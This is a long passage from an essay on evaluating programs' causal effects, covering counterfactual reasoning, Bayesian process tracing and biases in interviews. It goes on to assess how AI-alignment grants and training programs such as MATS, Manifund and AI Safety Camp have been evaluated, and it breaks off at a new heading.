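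Dawid and colleagues find that learning for whom a treatment works is usually more useful than observing more steps in the causal chain. Suppose the 12 percent who would succeed without treatment all have a relative who can offer them a job, and nobody else would find work untreated. If a treated person has no such relative and finds a job, the treatment caused it. Asking what would have happened without treatment also revealed the welder's helpful cousin, and a reliable answer to that question can be stronger evidence than any number of intact steps. The finding also supports realist evaluators' interest in the circumstances in which a program works, provided that somebody has established what happens in those circumstances without the program.

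### Stable conditions and dramatic effects

If the outcome never occurs without treatment, the range narrows to a single value. For example, if 30 percent of treated cases succeed and no untreated cases do, treatment caused all 30 successes in every 100 treated cases. Scriven's fried egg and a number of medical treatments are examples of this kind.

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to say when doctors can trust such evidence. In one of their examples, a child has a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out. The bead had been stuck for, say, two hours, which is 720 periods of ten seconds, and the cure took one such period. To avoid dividing by zero, they count half a spontaneous cure during the two hours:

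(1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

Removal was thus about 1,440 times as fast with the treatment as without it. One success might overstate how well the technique works, because doctors are more likely to report successes than failures. But the technique worked for 15 children in a series of 19, and Glasziou and colleagues thought this was enough to recommend it without a randomized trial.

The effect can be slower if the condition is stable enough. A port-wine stain is a birthmark that does not fade by itself after childhood. If one has stayed the same for ten years and then improves within three months of laser treatment, the ratio is 80. Their third example is an operation for severe heartburn. Before surgery, 95 percent of patients had abnormal test results, and afterwards 5 percent did, a ratio of about 20. This was enough to show that the operation works, but Glasziou and colleagues still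 wanted randomized trials to show whether it works better than drugs.

One proposed rule of thumb for attributing a difference in outcomes to a treatment has two conditions. The probability that the treated and untreated outcomes differ only by chance should be below 1 percent, and the ratio of the rates should be above 10. Differences between patients can easily produce a ratio of 2, but simulations suggest that only implausibly strong hidden differences could produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. The threshold of 10 was presented as a judgment that needs further testing.

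Doctors have drawn wrong conclusions from smaller ratios, such as the relative risks of about 2 or one half in non-randomized studies of hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene. In the arrhythmia trial, patients on the drugs died about 2.4 times as often as those on a placebo. Without random assignment, that ratio would have fallen well short of the threshold, even though the drugs did cause harm.

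Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) state the general principle more strongly in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*. They argue that a control group cannot improve the evidence if patients would almost certainly die soon without treatment. A trial may even make a proven treatment look less effective, because some control patients end up receiving it.

These examples still rely on a counterfactual. The doctor knows Y(0) from the same patient's history, or from other people who have had the condition. How well she knows it depends on how predictable the condition is, and Glasziou and colleagues rank conditions on that basis. A lodged bead is stable, and cataracts steadily worsen. Colds clear up without treatment, depression fluctuates, migraines come in episodes, and a stroke may never happen. The same drug can therefore need a trial for one use and not for another. When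 doctors first gave sulphonamides to women with severe infections after childbirth, many more survived than the doctors expected from earlier experience. In other conditions the benefits were less dramatic, and only careful trials could distinguish a moderate effect from none.

Most social programs deal with conditions that change without treatment. An evaluator who treated the trainees' unemployment as a stable condition would calculate an enormous ratio, when the true one is 60 to 54, or only 1.1. The problem is worse because people often enter a program at an unusually bad time. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* notes that many adults enroll in training because of a temporary shock such as losing a job. In a Los Angeles work-experience program, participants' earnings fell steeply before they entered. Such people are likely to earn more later, even if the program does nothing for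 them.

An evaluator can still use the rule for individual links. If none of the trainees could weld before a six-week course and nearly all of them can afterwards, she hardly needs a comparison group to conclude that the course taught them, since few people learn to weld by chance in six weeks. But when the chain is the only route to the outcome, the effect of the whole chain cannot be larger than the effect of its weakest link. If most of the new welders would have found equally good jobs without welding, the course did little for their employment, even though it greatly improved their skills.

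## Whether evaluators test a program's theory hard enough

Evaluators who report that every link in a causal chain held have usually relied on documents and interviews, and have had to judge how much each one proves. Critics such as Cook suspect that they judge this evidence too generously because they test theories against weak rival explanations, draw up theories after seeing the results, and are prone to confirmation bias. Evidence on how often this happens is limited, but there is some on each problem, and each has a proposed remedy.

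### How a weak rival flatters a program

Suppose a foundation paid for a research project, and an evaluator asks the grantee whether the grant was decisive, meaning that the project would not have happened without it. The grantee says it was. Before the interview, the evaluator thought there was a 50% chance that the grant was decisive. She also thinks a grantee whose grant was decisive would say so 9 times in 10.

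She needs one more number, the chance that a grantee would say this about a grant that was not decisive. That depends on what she thinks happened instead. Perhaps the grantee had finished the work before the money came. Few people in that position would call a grant decisive, so the evaluator puts the chance at 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

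(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 90 percent

The first part is the probability that the grant was decisive and the grantee says it was. The second part adds the probability that the grant was not decisive but she says it was.

Now suppose the alternative is that another funder would have paid. The grantee may never have learned of the other funder's interest, or she may know about it and hope for a second grant from this foundation. The evaluator thinks 7 in 10 such grantees would call the grant decisive:

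0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.80 = 56 percent

The grantee said the same thing in both cases, but against the stronger rival her statement barely moved the evaluator from even odds.

Leaving out a rival explanation has a similar effect. In the next table, the evaluator considers three explanations, the last being that the grantee's university would have covered the cost.

| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of hearing "decisive" | Product | Belief after |
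| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grant was decisive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 64% |
| The work was already finished | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 7% |
| The university would have paid | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 29% |

Each figure in the last column is that row's product divided by the total of 0.56. If the evaluator never considers the university explanation, she divides 0.36 by 0.40 and reports 90 percent instead of 64. She also misses that the interview raised the probability of the university explanation from 20 to 29 percent.

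Bennett points out in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* that evidence that fits a claim can still count against it. Suppose grantees who had other options flatter their funders more and call a grant decisive 9 times in 10, while grantees who depended on the grant call it decisive only 7 times in 10. If an evaluator starts out 50 percent confident that a grantee depended on the grant, hearing the grantee call it decisive lowers that confidence to 44 percent.

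More interviews may not help much. If an interviewee has a 0.9 chance of supporting the theory when it is true and a 0.7 chance when it is false, an evaluator would need nine independent supportive statements to raise her confidence in the theory from 50 to 90 percent. Nine colleagues who all hope for the same renewal are not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine independent statements would be.

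### Finding rivals worth testing

Bennett considers leaving out a viable explanation one of the most common mistakes in case study research. He tells evaluators to look for explanations in four places: the program's own theory, in all the versions its staff hold; accounts from other people involved and from journalists; social science theories about the kind of outcome in question; and a standard list of things that mislead evaluators. For a training course, an evaluator using that list would ask whether the local economy recovered during the year, whether the trainees grew older and steadier, whether staff admitted the easiest cases, and whether another agency was helping the same people.

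He also wants evaluators to test every explanation equally hard. They often trace the program's theory in depth but examine the alternatives only briefly. A rival explanation will have little evidence behind it if nobody has investigated it.

*Developing robust approaches to evaluating social programmes* (Sampson, 2007) describes an evaluation in which this effort changed the conclusion. Sampson and her colleagues studied three projects that employed advocates to support women who had suffered domestic violence. The theory was that an advocate's help would lead a woman to decide to take steps that would end the violence, such as going to court. Violence was more likely to stop when advocates worked intensively with a woman. One project worked intensively with 22 percent of the women, compared with 13 and 8 percent in the others. It also cost much less, at £317 for each referral its staff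 actively worked on, compared with £835 and £850 in the others.

The evaluators wrote down hypotheses that would disprove the value of advocacy and treated the successful project as the anomaly, rather than simply recommending it as cheap and effective. They judged that the agencies referring women to the project thought its main purpose was to help with legal action. Those agencies therefore mostly sent women who had already decided to leave and were willing to go to court. According to the theory, advocates would influence the decision to leave, but these advocates helped only with the legal process. Sampson concluded that she could not call the project a success.

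Within that project, the expected steps of referral, support, legal action and an end to the violence would have appeared to occur in the right order. The evaluators noticed the problem because two similar projects looked so different. Sampson presents selection as the most plausible explanation but doesn't claim to have proven it, and gives no count of how many women had already made up their minds. Still, selection was a serious enough rival explanation that a careful funder would not have ignored it.

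Sampson's approach comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that one black swan can refute the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. She therefore objects to Connell and Kubisch's view that each predicted event should add to an evaluator's confidence. Her objection goes a little too far, because a predicted event does add confidence if it was unlikely under the rival explanations. The grant example shows how to work out how much. Sampson also admits that evaluators have to stop inventing rival explanations at some point, and that when they stop often depends on their budgets.

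### Putting numbers on the evidence

Evaluators who trace causal chains usually weigh evidence informally. In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, a guide for a Swedish government committee on aid, Befani (2021) proposes that they use Bayes' rule explicitly. The evaluator first states the theory in enough detail to test it. The evaluator then decides what evidence would greatly strengthen or weaken the theory, and plans data collection around that evidence. Finally, the evaluator estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be if the theory were true and if it were false, and updates their confidence in the theory.

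One of Befani's examples is the claim that an organization's research paper influenced another institution's policy. The table uses invented figures for two tests of this claim and starts from even odds that the claim is true.

| Evidence | Chance if the paper had influence | Chance if it had none | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy repeats passages from the paper | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
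| The institution had the paper before it wrote the policy | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |

Process tracers call evidence like the repeated passages a "smoking gun." Finding it strongly supports the theory, but its absence means little because most influential papers leave no such trace. The date of receipt is a "hoop test," which the theory must pass to survive. Passing proves little because institutions ignore many of the papers they receive. Evaluators who use only hoop tests, and report only the ones the theory passed, can collect a lot of evidence and still learn little.

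Befani thinks the method protects evaluators from two errors. One is conservatism, the tendency to change one's mind too little. In one experiment, people drew balls from one of two bags without knowing which. One bag held 700 red and 300 blue balls, and the other held the reverse. After drawing 8 red and 4 blue balls, people on average put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at about 70 percent, when it was actually 97 percent.

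The other error is confirmation bias, which Befani says the method can reduce but not remove. An evaluator who wants the theory to be true may underestimate how likely the same evidence would be if it were false, which makes the evidence she finds look stronger than it is. She may also underestimate how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true, so that failing to find it counts little against the theory. Befani therefore advises readers to be suspicious of low estimates of either probability when a commissioner has a stake in the theory.

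One objection is that the probabilities are themselves judgments. The experimenters could say that 97 percent was right and 70 percent was wrong because they knew what was in the bags, but nobody knows how often a grantee would exaggerate. A formula cannot correct a bad estimate, and a result such as "64 percent" may give readers false confidence in a guess.

Befani answers that evaluators make these judgments anyway, and that stating them as numbers lets others challenge them. Evaluators who dislike numbers can use verbal ratings with stated ranges, such as "high confidence" for 0.85 to 0.95 and "cautious confidence" for 0.70 to 0.85. Suppose an evaluator has high confidence that a grantee would call a grant decisive if it was, and cautious confidence that the grantee would say the same if another funder had been ready to pay. If the evaluator starts at even odds and the grantee calls the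 grant decisive, the probability that it was ends up between 50 and 58 percent. A colleague who shares the first judgment but has cautious confidence that the grantee would *not* call the grant decisive if another funder had been ready to pay ends up between 74 and 86 percent. The two can then see that they disagree about how honest grantees are when they have other options, and can look for evidence on that.

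Befani suggests getting the estimates from past frequencies, computer simulations, or experts who follow a formal procedure. In one such procedure, SHELF, experts discuss the question and agree on a range. She thought it would be easy to adapt to evaluation but had not fully tested it. Bennett adds that evaluators can try several starting beliefs to see whether the conclusion changes. He warns that the calculations soon become tedious, and recommends them only for the few pieces of evidence that best distinguish between the explanations.

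Past frequencies would be the most convincing of these sources, but theory-based evaluations often lack the data to calculate them. The 0.7 in the grant example is a rate among grantees whose projects would have gone ahead anyway, so to measure it, somebody must have found such grantees and recorded what they said. Without that data, the evaluator has to assume a rate, but using the formula requires her to write that assumption down.

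### What reviews of practice have found

Weiss observed in 1997 that many evaluators developed a program theory but didn't use it to guide the evaluation. This now seems less common, partly because many programs use their theory to choose what to measure. But an evaluator who uses a theory may still have adjusted it to fit the results, and readers may be unable to tell. Birckmayer and Weiss had a similar difficulty in their six cases.

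In *A Systematic Review of Theory-Driven Evaluation Practice from 1990 to 2009*, Coryn and colleagues (2011) examined 45 published evaluations to see how closely they followed the principles set out by the method's leading theorists. The review is useful for checking claims by both critics and supporters, but it cannot show how accurate the method is, because an evaluation can follow every principle and still reach the wrong conclusion about the cause.

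A post on AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, uses a larger review of 131 published theory-based evaluations to discuss how evaluators develop their theories and whether they draw on social science. The source of a theory matters for the charge about diagrams, because a theory taken from earlier research at least existed before the evaluator saw her data, while one she drew up with the program's staff may not have.

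Reviews of contribution analysis, Mayne's method, suggest that evaluators have spent more effort developing it than testing it. Toulemonde and Delahais (2012), in *Applying contribution analysis*, wrote that people had advocated and discussed the method more than they had applied it. They drew on five evaluations of European Union policies and needed five years of practice to learn to write contribution stories and make claims from them. In *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, Nielsen and Lemire later reviewed the published articles and found that work over the previous ten years had focused on improving the method and explaining the theory behind its claims. They still wanted a broader base of applications. Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues, in *The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions*, described the method's application to health programs as largely unexplored.

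Bennett reports that almost all completed program evaluations using process tracing have relied on its traditional, informal version. His complaints about omitted rival explanations and uneven scrutiny come from long experience with the method, but he doesn't count how often these problems occur.

It is therefore unclear how often evaluators fix their theory beforehand, test a serious rival or reject the program's theory. Published evaluations may also be better than the many that funders do not publish. Evaluators can reject a theory, as White's team did in Bangladesh and Sampson did with the advocacy project. But both had cases outside the program or project to compare it with, so neither is a good example of what evaluators do when they can study only the program.

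### A dated theory with stated refuting results

The usual remedy for diagrams drawn after the fact is to write down and date the theory before collecting the evidence. The evaluator of the training course might write that the course gets people into work by teaching them a trade, and that she will give up this explanation if fewer than half of the trainees who find jobs use the trade at work. If the figure turns out to be 30 percent, readers will know that she should drop the explanation by her own rule.

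Registering a standard in advance is of little use unless the test is demanding. In a September working paper, the software company Causal Map (2026) reported using an AI model to compare a theory with 19 household interviews. The theory had eight links, running from training through better farming and health practices to wellbeing. Three days before the reported run, the company registered that it would count the theory as fully supported if every link had at least two supporting sources. The software found 572 supporting passages, with at least 56 for each link, and the theory passed.

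Causal Map itself calls this verdict "close to uninformative". The threshold was so low that the theory could hardly have failed, and the software counted passages, many of which came from the same people. This was a trial run on an example project, and the company admits that it does not show the software would have reached a different answer if the theory had been wrong.

The working paper makes one useful distinction, between a link that the evidence contradicts and a link that nobody mentioned. If trainees say the course taught them nothing, that is evidence against the theory, but if nobody asked what they learned, the evaluator has found a gap in her interviews. The first version of the software wrongly marked all eight links as ones nobody had mentioned because it did not recognize the names of the counts.

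A strict rule against changing the theory would also be a mistake. Bennett argues that researchers can develop a theory from a case and test it on the same case if they use different evidence. A doctor who suspects a rare illness because of an unexpected test result will order another test for the same patient rather than wait for a new patient. An evaluator can likewise test a revised theory on the same program if she records when and why she changed it, and then looks for evidence she has not yet seen.

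Bennett thinks program evaluators have an advantage here over historians and political scientists, who usually study events after they happen. A funder can specify in advance what evidence it will want, including evidence on rival explanations, and have staff collect it from the start. But staff who know the indicators can aim for good numbers instead of good results. For instance, if the indicator is the number of trainees who pass a welding test, the teachers can make the test easier. Bennett advises funders to choose measures that staff can meet only by carrying out the program as intended. He admits that such measures are hard to design and may stop staff from improving a program whose theory was wrong.

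### Why interviews tend to confirm the chain

An evaluator who has a strong rival explanation and a dated theory may still get misleading answers. White and Phillips collected evidence on why, partly from psychologists' research on how people explain events.

Some respondents say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, which is called courtesy bias. In Madagascar, people interviewed as they left a health facility reported more satisfaction with their treatment than people in household surveys of the same areas. The same gap did not appear on more objective matters, such as the condition of the facility and whether supplies were available. In Ghana, researchers found that new cookstoves did not reduce people's exposure to harmful fumes, yet people with the stoves reported better health. The training for the stoves had stressed the health benefits. White and Phillips think the respondents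 were probably being polite, though they may have felt better because they expected to.

The Ghanaian case is especially awkward for evaluators who check causal chains, because with only the interviews they would have recorded that people received stoves, learned about their benefits and became healthier. The only measurement that did not depend on anyone's opinion showed that a step in the middle of the chain had failed.

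People also give too much credit to individuals and too little to circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In experiments, people recognize more easily that an outcome depends on individual characteristics than that it depends on the situation. Someone explaining why a new law passed may therefore talk about a brilliant campaigner and forget that an election had just changed the government.

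Self-serving bias leads people to claim credit for success and blame others for failure. In experiments, teachers credited their own methods when pupils did well and blamed the pupils when they did badly, although the experimenters had arranged for the teaching to make no difference. Organizations such as the World Bank do this too. The Bank took credit when economies improved after its structural adjustment programs, which tied loans to economic reforms, but tended to blame governments for carrying out its advice incompletely when economies did not improve. It also dated the start of reform from its first adjustment loan, overlooking the countries' own earlier efforts.

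White and Phillips think these biases generally lead people to overstate a program's role. This seems right for program staff, but the direction is less certain for grantees and trainees. A researcher who succeeds may thank her funder out of courtesy, or credit her own talent and hardly mention the money. An evaluator doesn't know which tendency was stronger, so she can't discount every answer by a fixed amount.

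Evaluators may be biased by wanting another contract, and White and Phillips suspect that friendship with program staff matters even more. Evaluators also give more weight to people they have met. In one experiment, subjects watched a video of a conversation that showed only one of the two speakers, and most thought the speaker they had seen played the more important part. Evaluators of aid programs mostly interview the agency's staff, other outside agencies and selected officials. They rarely speak to members of parliament, village chiefs, trade unions or journalists, so their choice of interviewees is likely to make them overestimate the agency's role.

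### Whether participants know what would have happened

An evaluator may not need a comparison group if participants can say accurately what would have happened to them without the program. Several studies have tested whether participants can do this.

*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (2018), by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, used a Nigerian business-plan competition that chose many of its winners at random. Winners received about $50,000 on average. McKenzie asked them how their businesses would have done without the prize, and asked the losers how theirs would have done with it. The random selection let him measure the prize's effects and compare them with these answers. The winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. The losers were fairly accurate about whether they would have had a business, but greatly overestimated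 how large it would have become. The answers also did not show which kinds of people had benefited most.

In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Jeffrey Smith, Alexander Whalley and Nathaniel Wilcox compared participants' opinions of whether a program had helped them with experimental estimates of its effect on people like them. They used the same study of American job training in which Glynn and Kashin tested the front-door method. The opinions bore little relation to the estimates. The opinions did track how well people were doing afterwards and how much their situation had improved since they joined. Participants seem to have based their answers on these, which are easier to judge than the program's effect.

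*Retrospective Pretest and Counterfactual Self-Report* reports an experiment that suggests the same thing. The researchers surveyed graduate students in education about their confidence in doing research. They asked a random half of the students how confident they would be without their degree program, and the other half how confident they had been before it. Both groups also rated their present confidence. The two sets of answers were practically identical, and so were the effects calculated from them.

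This could be correct if the students would have gained no confidence during those years outside the program. But nothing in the result suggests that students thought about the years they would have spent elsewhere. If the trainees on the job-training course answered the same way, their evaluator would have only a before-and-after comparison.

These findings are a serious problem for the European Commission guide's suggestion that evaluators ask people what they would have done without a policy. White and Phillips also see little or no value in asking beneficiaries directly whether a program caused a change. Interviews can still be useful, however. The welder was a good witness because she knew about her cousin's job offer and an evaluator could call him to confirm it, whereas McKenzie's winners had to estimate the size of a business that never existed. An evaluator can draw more reliable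 conclusions if she asks about offers, plans and dates, and works out the counterfactual herself.

### Independent evaluators and blinded interviews

One remedy for biased interviews is to give the work to someone independent of the program. This excludes evaluators who designed the program and want it to succeed, but an independent consultant may still hope for another contract or have made friends with the staff. White and Phillips also recommend recording interviews, comparing notes taken by several people, avoiding leading questions, and checking each account against those of people with different interests. These precautions are sensible, but checking one account against another works only if the two sources are not biased in the same direction.

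The Qualitative Impact Protocol goes further by hiding the program's identity, which makes it harder for respondents to praise the program out of politeness. James Copestake and colleagues at the University of Bath developed it for studying development programs. Neither the interviewers nor the respondents know which organization or project the study concerns. Interviewers ask what has changed in a household's life over a given period, and why. Analysts who know the program's theory then sort the answers by whether respondents named the program without prompting, described changes that fit its theory, or gave some other reason for the changes.

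The Madagascar figures suggest why blinding might help, since people gave better ratings when the interviewer seemed to belong to the clinic. They aren't a direct test, because patients leaving a clinic differ from the households in a representative survey. Blinding also doesn't remove other biases. A farmer who overrates her own skill will do so whoever asks, and a family may sincerely credit a program for a good harvest that the weather would have brought anyway. Some programs are also too distinctive to hide. If only one organization has ever paid for a certain kind of work, respondents will guess who is behind the survey.

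### Whether the remedies make conclusions more accurate

All these remedies make it easier to see how an evaluator reached her conclusion, but the evidence that they make the conclusion more likely to be true is mostly indirect. Bennett, who concludes that explicit Bayesian process tracing "holds promise, but not yet proof", cites research showing that training in Bayesian reasoning can improve forecasts, and that people make less biased judgments if they actively consider alternative explanations. This is encouraging, but evaluators seldom find out whether they were right, so they have fewer chances to correct bad habits than forecasters, who find out soon.

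Recent work has mostly set standards or built tools. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) says it convened a community of practice in 2025 because, as contribution analysis spread, practices varied so much that people struggled to tell what made an application good. IEG's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* describes good practice for producing clear and credible accounts. If evaluators follow it, their reports should be easier to compare, but that would not show that their causal claims are correct, just as Causal Map's 572 passages did not.

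Researchers could test the remedies by taking programs that already have reliable randomized results, hiding those results, and giving evaluators only the evidence from participants. Half the evaluators, chosen at random, would work as usual. The other half would have to date their theory, state strong rival explanations and estimate how likely the evidence was under each one. The researchers would then see which half came closer to the randomized results. They should include programs that failed, because an evaluator who approves of everything will look accurate if every program worked.

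## How alignment grants have been evaluated so far

Alignment grants mostly pay for people's time. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who managed the fund, list $316,000 for MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast on alignment research. They also approved $220,000 for a researcher to spend a year studying how trained AI systems work internally.

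### The chain from money to lower risk

A funder of alignment research usually expects something like this:

1. A researcher works on a problem that she would otherwise have left alone or reached later.
2. She finds something useful, such as a test that shows when an AI system is deceiving its users.
3. Other researchers check the result and build on it.
4. AI companies or governments put it to use.
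5. AI systems become less likely to cause a catastrophe.

A training program adds earlier steps, in which participants learn to do research and find jobs in the field. Evaluators can see whether a researcher published something and, with more work, find out who used it, but nobody can yet observe the last step. The first step raises the question of additionality, which is how much of the funded work would not have happened, or would have happened later or worse, without the grant.

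*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), opens with an older grant for which every step in the causal chain seems to have occurred. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the task force's report, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president. Nunn recalled that the report had an "astounding effect". Later in 1991, the senators introduced a law that by 2013 had led to the dismantling of more than 7,600 warheads.

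But a footnote quotes Carter's recollection that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The grant may therefore have improved the law or sped up its passage without causing it. Open Philanthropy tells the story as inspiration rather than evaluation, but an evaluator would need to start with Carter's recollection.

### Why funders rarely hold lotteries

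Few alignment projects resemble one another closely enough to compare. Manifund, a charity that gives budgets to experts called regrantors and lets them choose projects, made 146 grants in its 2025 funding cycle. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that these grants paid for a feature film, a musical, a $500 trip to a conference and research on superintelligence, among other things.

Even ten similar projects on each side of a lottery would reveal little. Suppose that funded projects produce a useful paper 60 percent of the time and unfunded ones 40 percent of the time. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far chance would typically move it, is:

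√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.22

Chance alone would typically shift the result by 22 percentage points, which is more than the true effect of 20.

Comparing funded researchers with rejected applicants can also understate what a grant achieved, because results spread. If a funded researcher publishes a better way to test AI systems, rejected applicants can use it to improve their own work, which narrows the gap between the groups. It may also take years to learn whether a company will adopt the method.

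Training programs have enough applicants to admit some by lottery. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 round of MATS (MATS 2026). *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters 2026) audited 17 such programs, and a reader proposed that MATS randomize admission among its best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities, so even slightly worse choices could have serious consequences, especially for the most valuable mentors.

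Kidd's objection depends on how well selectors can rank people near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues, in which the two strongest performers had first looked "somewhat above average" and "below average". These are only one person's ratings, but if they are typical, a lottery among borderline applicants would choose almost as well as selectors do. Kidd also said that MATS mainly tries to speed people into the field and does not aim for every job to depend on it. The claim that MATS speeds people up is still counterfactual, because an evaluator can only measure a speed-up against when the same people would have entered the field without MATS.

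### When nobody knows whether the goal is good

Suppose a grantee campaigns for tighter regulation of AI and wins. Open Philanthropy writes that such rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favoring countries with lower safety standards. It calls this "sign uncertainty" because the value of reaching the goal could be positive or negative.

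Its worked example compares two grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Their expected values are:

first grant: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

second grant: 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20

The possibility of harm doubles the cost of each expected unit of benefit, from $25,000 to $50,000. An evaluator could prove that the second grantee caused the new law and still not know whether to count it as a success.

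Open Philanthropy found this problem more common in AI governance than in technical research, but technical work has it too. Kidd points out that alignment researchers seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI models on people's ratings, has made AI safer or more dangerous.

### Coefficient Giving's private reviews

Funders and programs have published some assessments of their work. Readers of these assessments need to know whether anyone wrote down the theory before seeing the results, whether the evaluator tested a serious rival explanation, who judged the work, and whether anyone compared outcomes with and without the funding.

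Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mostly reports funding totals. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It presents these sums as a sign that it is finding more projects worth backing, not as results. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. This speed leaves less time to write down what a grant should achieve and what would happen without it, though it may well be worth the extra mistakes if powerful AI is only a few years away.

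In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder's staff write that they have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and have learned from watching "what impact those grants did or didn't have" and from private information about grantees. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has done several highly detailed investigations of MATS but has never published them.

Kidd suspects that such reviews could be better than an outsider's, because judging alignment work takes technical knowledge that few professional evaluators have. One reader of the audit replied that grantmakers specialize in choosing among proposals, which is a different skill from measuring what a program caused. Both arguments are reasonable, but outsiders can't tell which applies here without seeing the reviews. For instance, they can't check whether anyone asked what MATS's alumni would have done without the program.

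### Training programs and their alumni

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, searched what the 17 programs had published, using an AI model for the first pass. She found that none had published a comparison group and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted.

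She also explains why job placements are weak evidence. A placement adds someone to the field only if the graduate would not have found such a job anyway *and* the employer would not have hired somebody equally good. Take 100 graduates with jobs in AI safety. If 60 of them would have found one without the program, and employers would have filled 30 of the other 40 posts just as well, then the program's contribution is:

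100 − 60 − 30 = 10

A program that surveys only its graduates might learn something about the 60, but it would have to ask employers about the 30. None of the 17 had published anything on that.

MATS asked about counterfactuals in its 2024 alumni analysis. Of those who answered, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, and 10 percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months. Thomas-Walters notes that the response rate was 46 percent and that combining "possibly" with "probably" produces a generous total. She gives more weight to the finding that 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen may well have found their own way into the field, though their willingness to attend unpaid does not show that they would have learned as much elsewhere.

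A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses, of which MATS analyzed 106 by cohort. All ten respondents from two earlier cohorts had published something since the program, compared with a third of the 18 from the most recent cohort. The recent graduates had had less time to publish, so a program's apparent success can depend on when its alumni are surveyed. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and calls the survey evidence of an upper bound on its impact. The publication rates are not strictly an upper bound, because MATS counted missing answers as "no", which lowers them. The employment figures are hard to use because a table puts between 83 and 100 percent of each cohort at AI safety organizations, while the accompanying text gives a range of 50 to 80 percent or more.

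The survey is more useful for understanding how MATS helps people. Respondents named better research skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. If MATS helps mainly by improving skills, the field gains more capable researchers. A stronger résumé or a reference may only help one qualified candidate beat another, as the certificate might have done in the job-training example.

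AI Safety Camp, which operates on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that participants were already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more active might not have needed the camp. The camp published this strong rival explanation along with the estimate least favorable to it. Thomas-Walters suggests that programs with more money tend to publish less careful evidence. Kidd offers a simpler explanation, that the camp had struggled to raise funds and so had more to gain from an outside assessment.

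### Manifund's regrants

Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons next to their grants, so readers can see what a regrantor expected before the results came in. Most of these reasons are short, and many amount to confidence in the people. In 2025, Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* looked back at some of Manifund's older grants and picked out three that he thought had gone well, though he called his judgments "low-confidence hot takes". Richardson had recently joined Manifund, and his review also invited donors to fund the next round.

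One of the three supported the team that became Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside an AI model during training. Four regrantors gave it $143,200 in late 2023. The team later published many papers and received $500,000 from another fund. Richardson writes that the team would probably have found the later money anyway, but that Manifund helped it start several months sooner. This claim is modest and believable. His evidence is his own judgment and a statement from Jesse Hoogland, who leads the team and had received the grant.

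MATS also takes some credit for Timaeus. Kidd quoted Hoogland's estimate that its line of research would probably have emerged anyway but that "we probably accelerated it by more than a year". Both accounts could be true, since Hoogland may have needed the training and the money, but adding Manifund's months to MATS's year may count much of the same time twice. The two organizations' judgments are also not independent, because Kidd was one of the four regrantors and another, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson treats Hubinger's connection as an advantage because it gave him private knowledge of the team, but White and Phillips warned that this sort of friendship can make an evaluator generous.

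Richardson's review of a smaller grant is more balanced. Two regrantors gave $9,000 toward an updated survey of AI safety research. The update received about half as many forum votes as the previous edition, and a planned version for policymakers never came out. Richardson would still have made the grant, but reports that one of the regrantors was less sure. Such judgments matter for future spending because *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recommends raising the budgets of regrantors who "make good grants".

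### The Long-Term Future Fund's second thoughts

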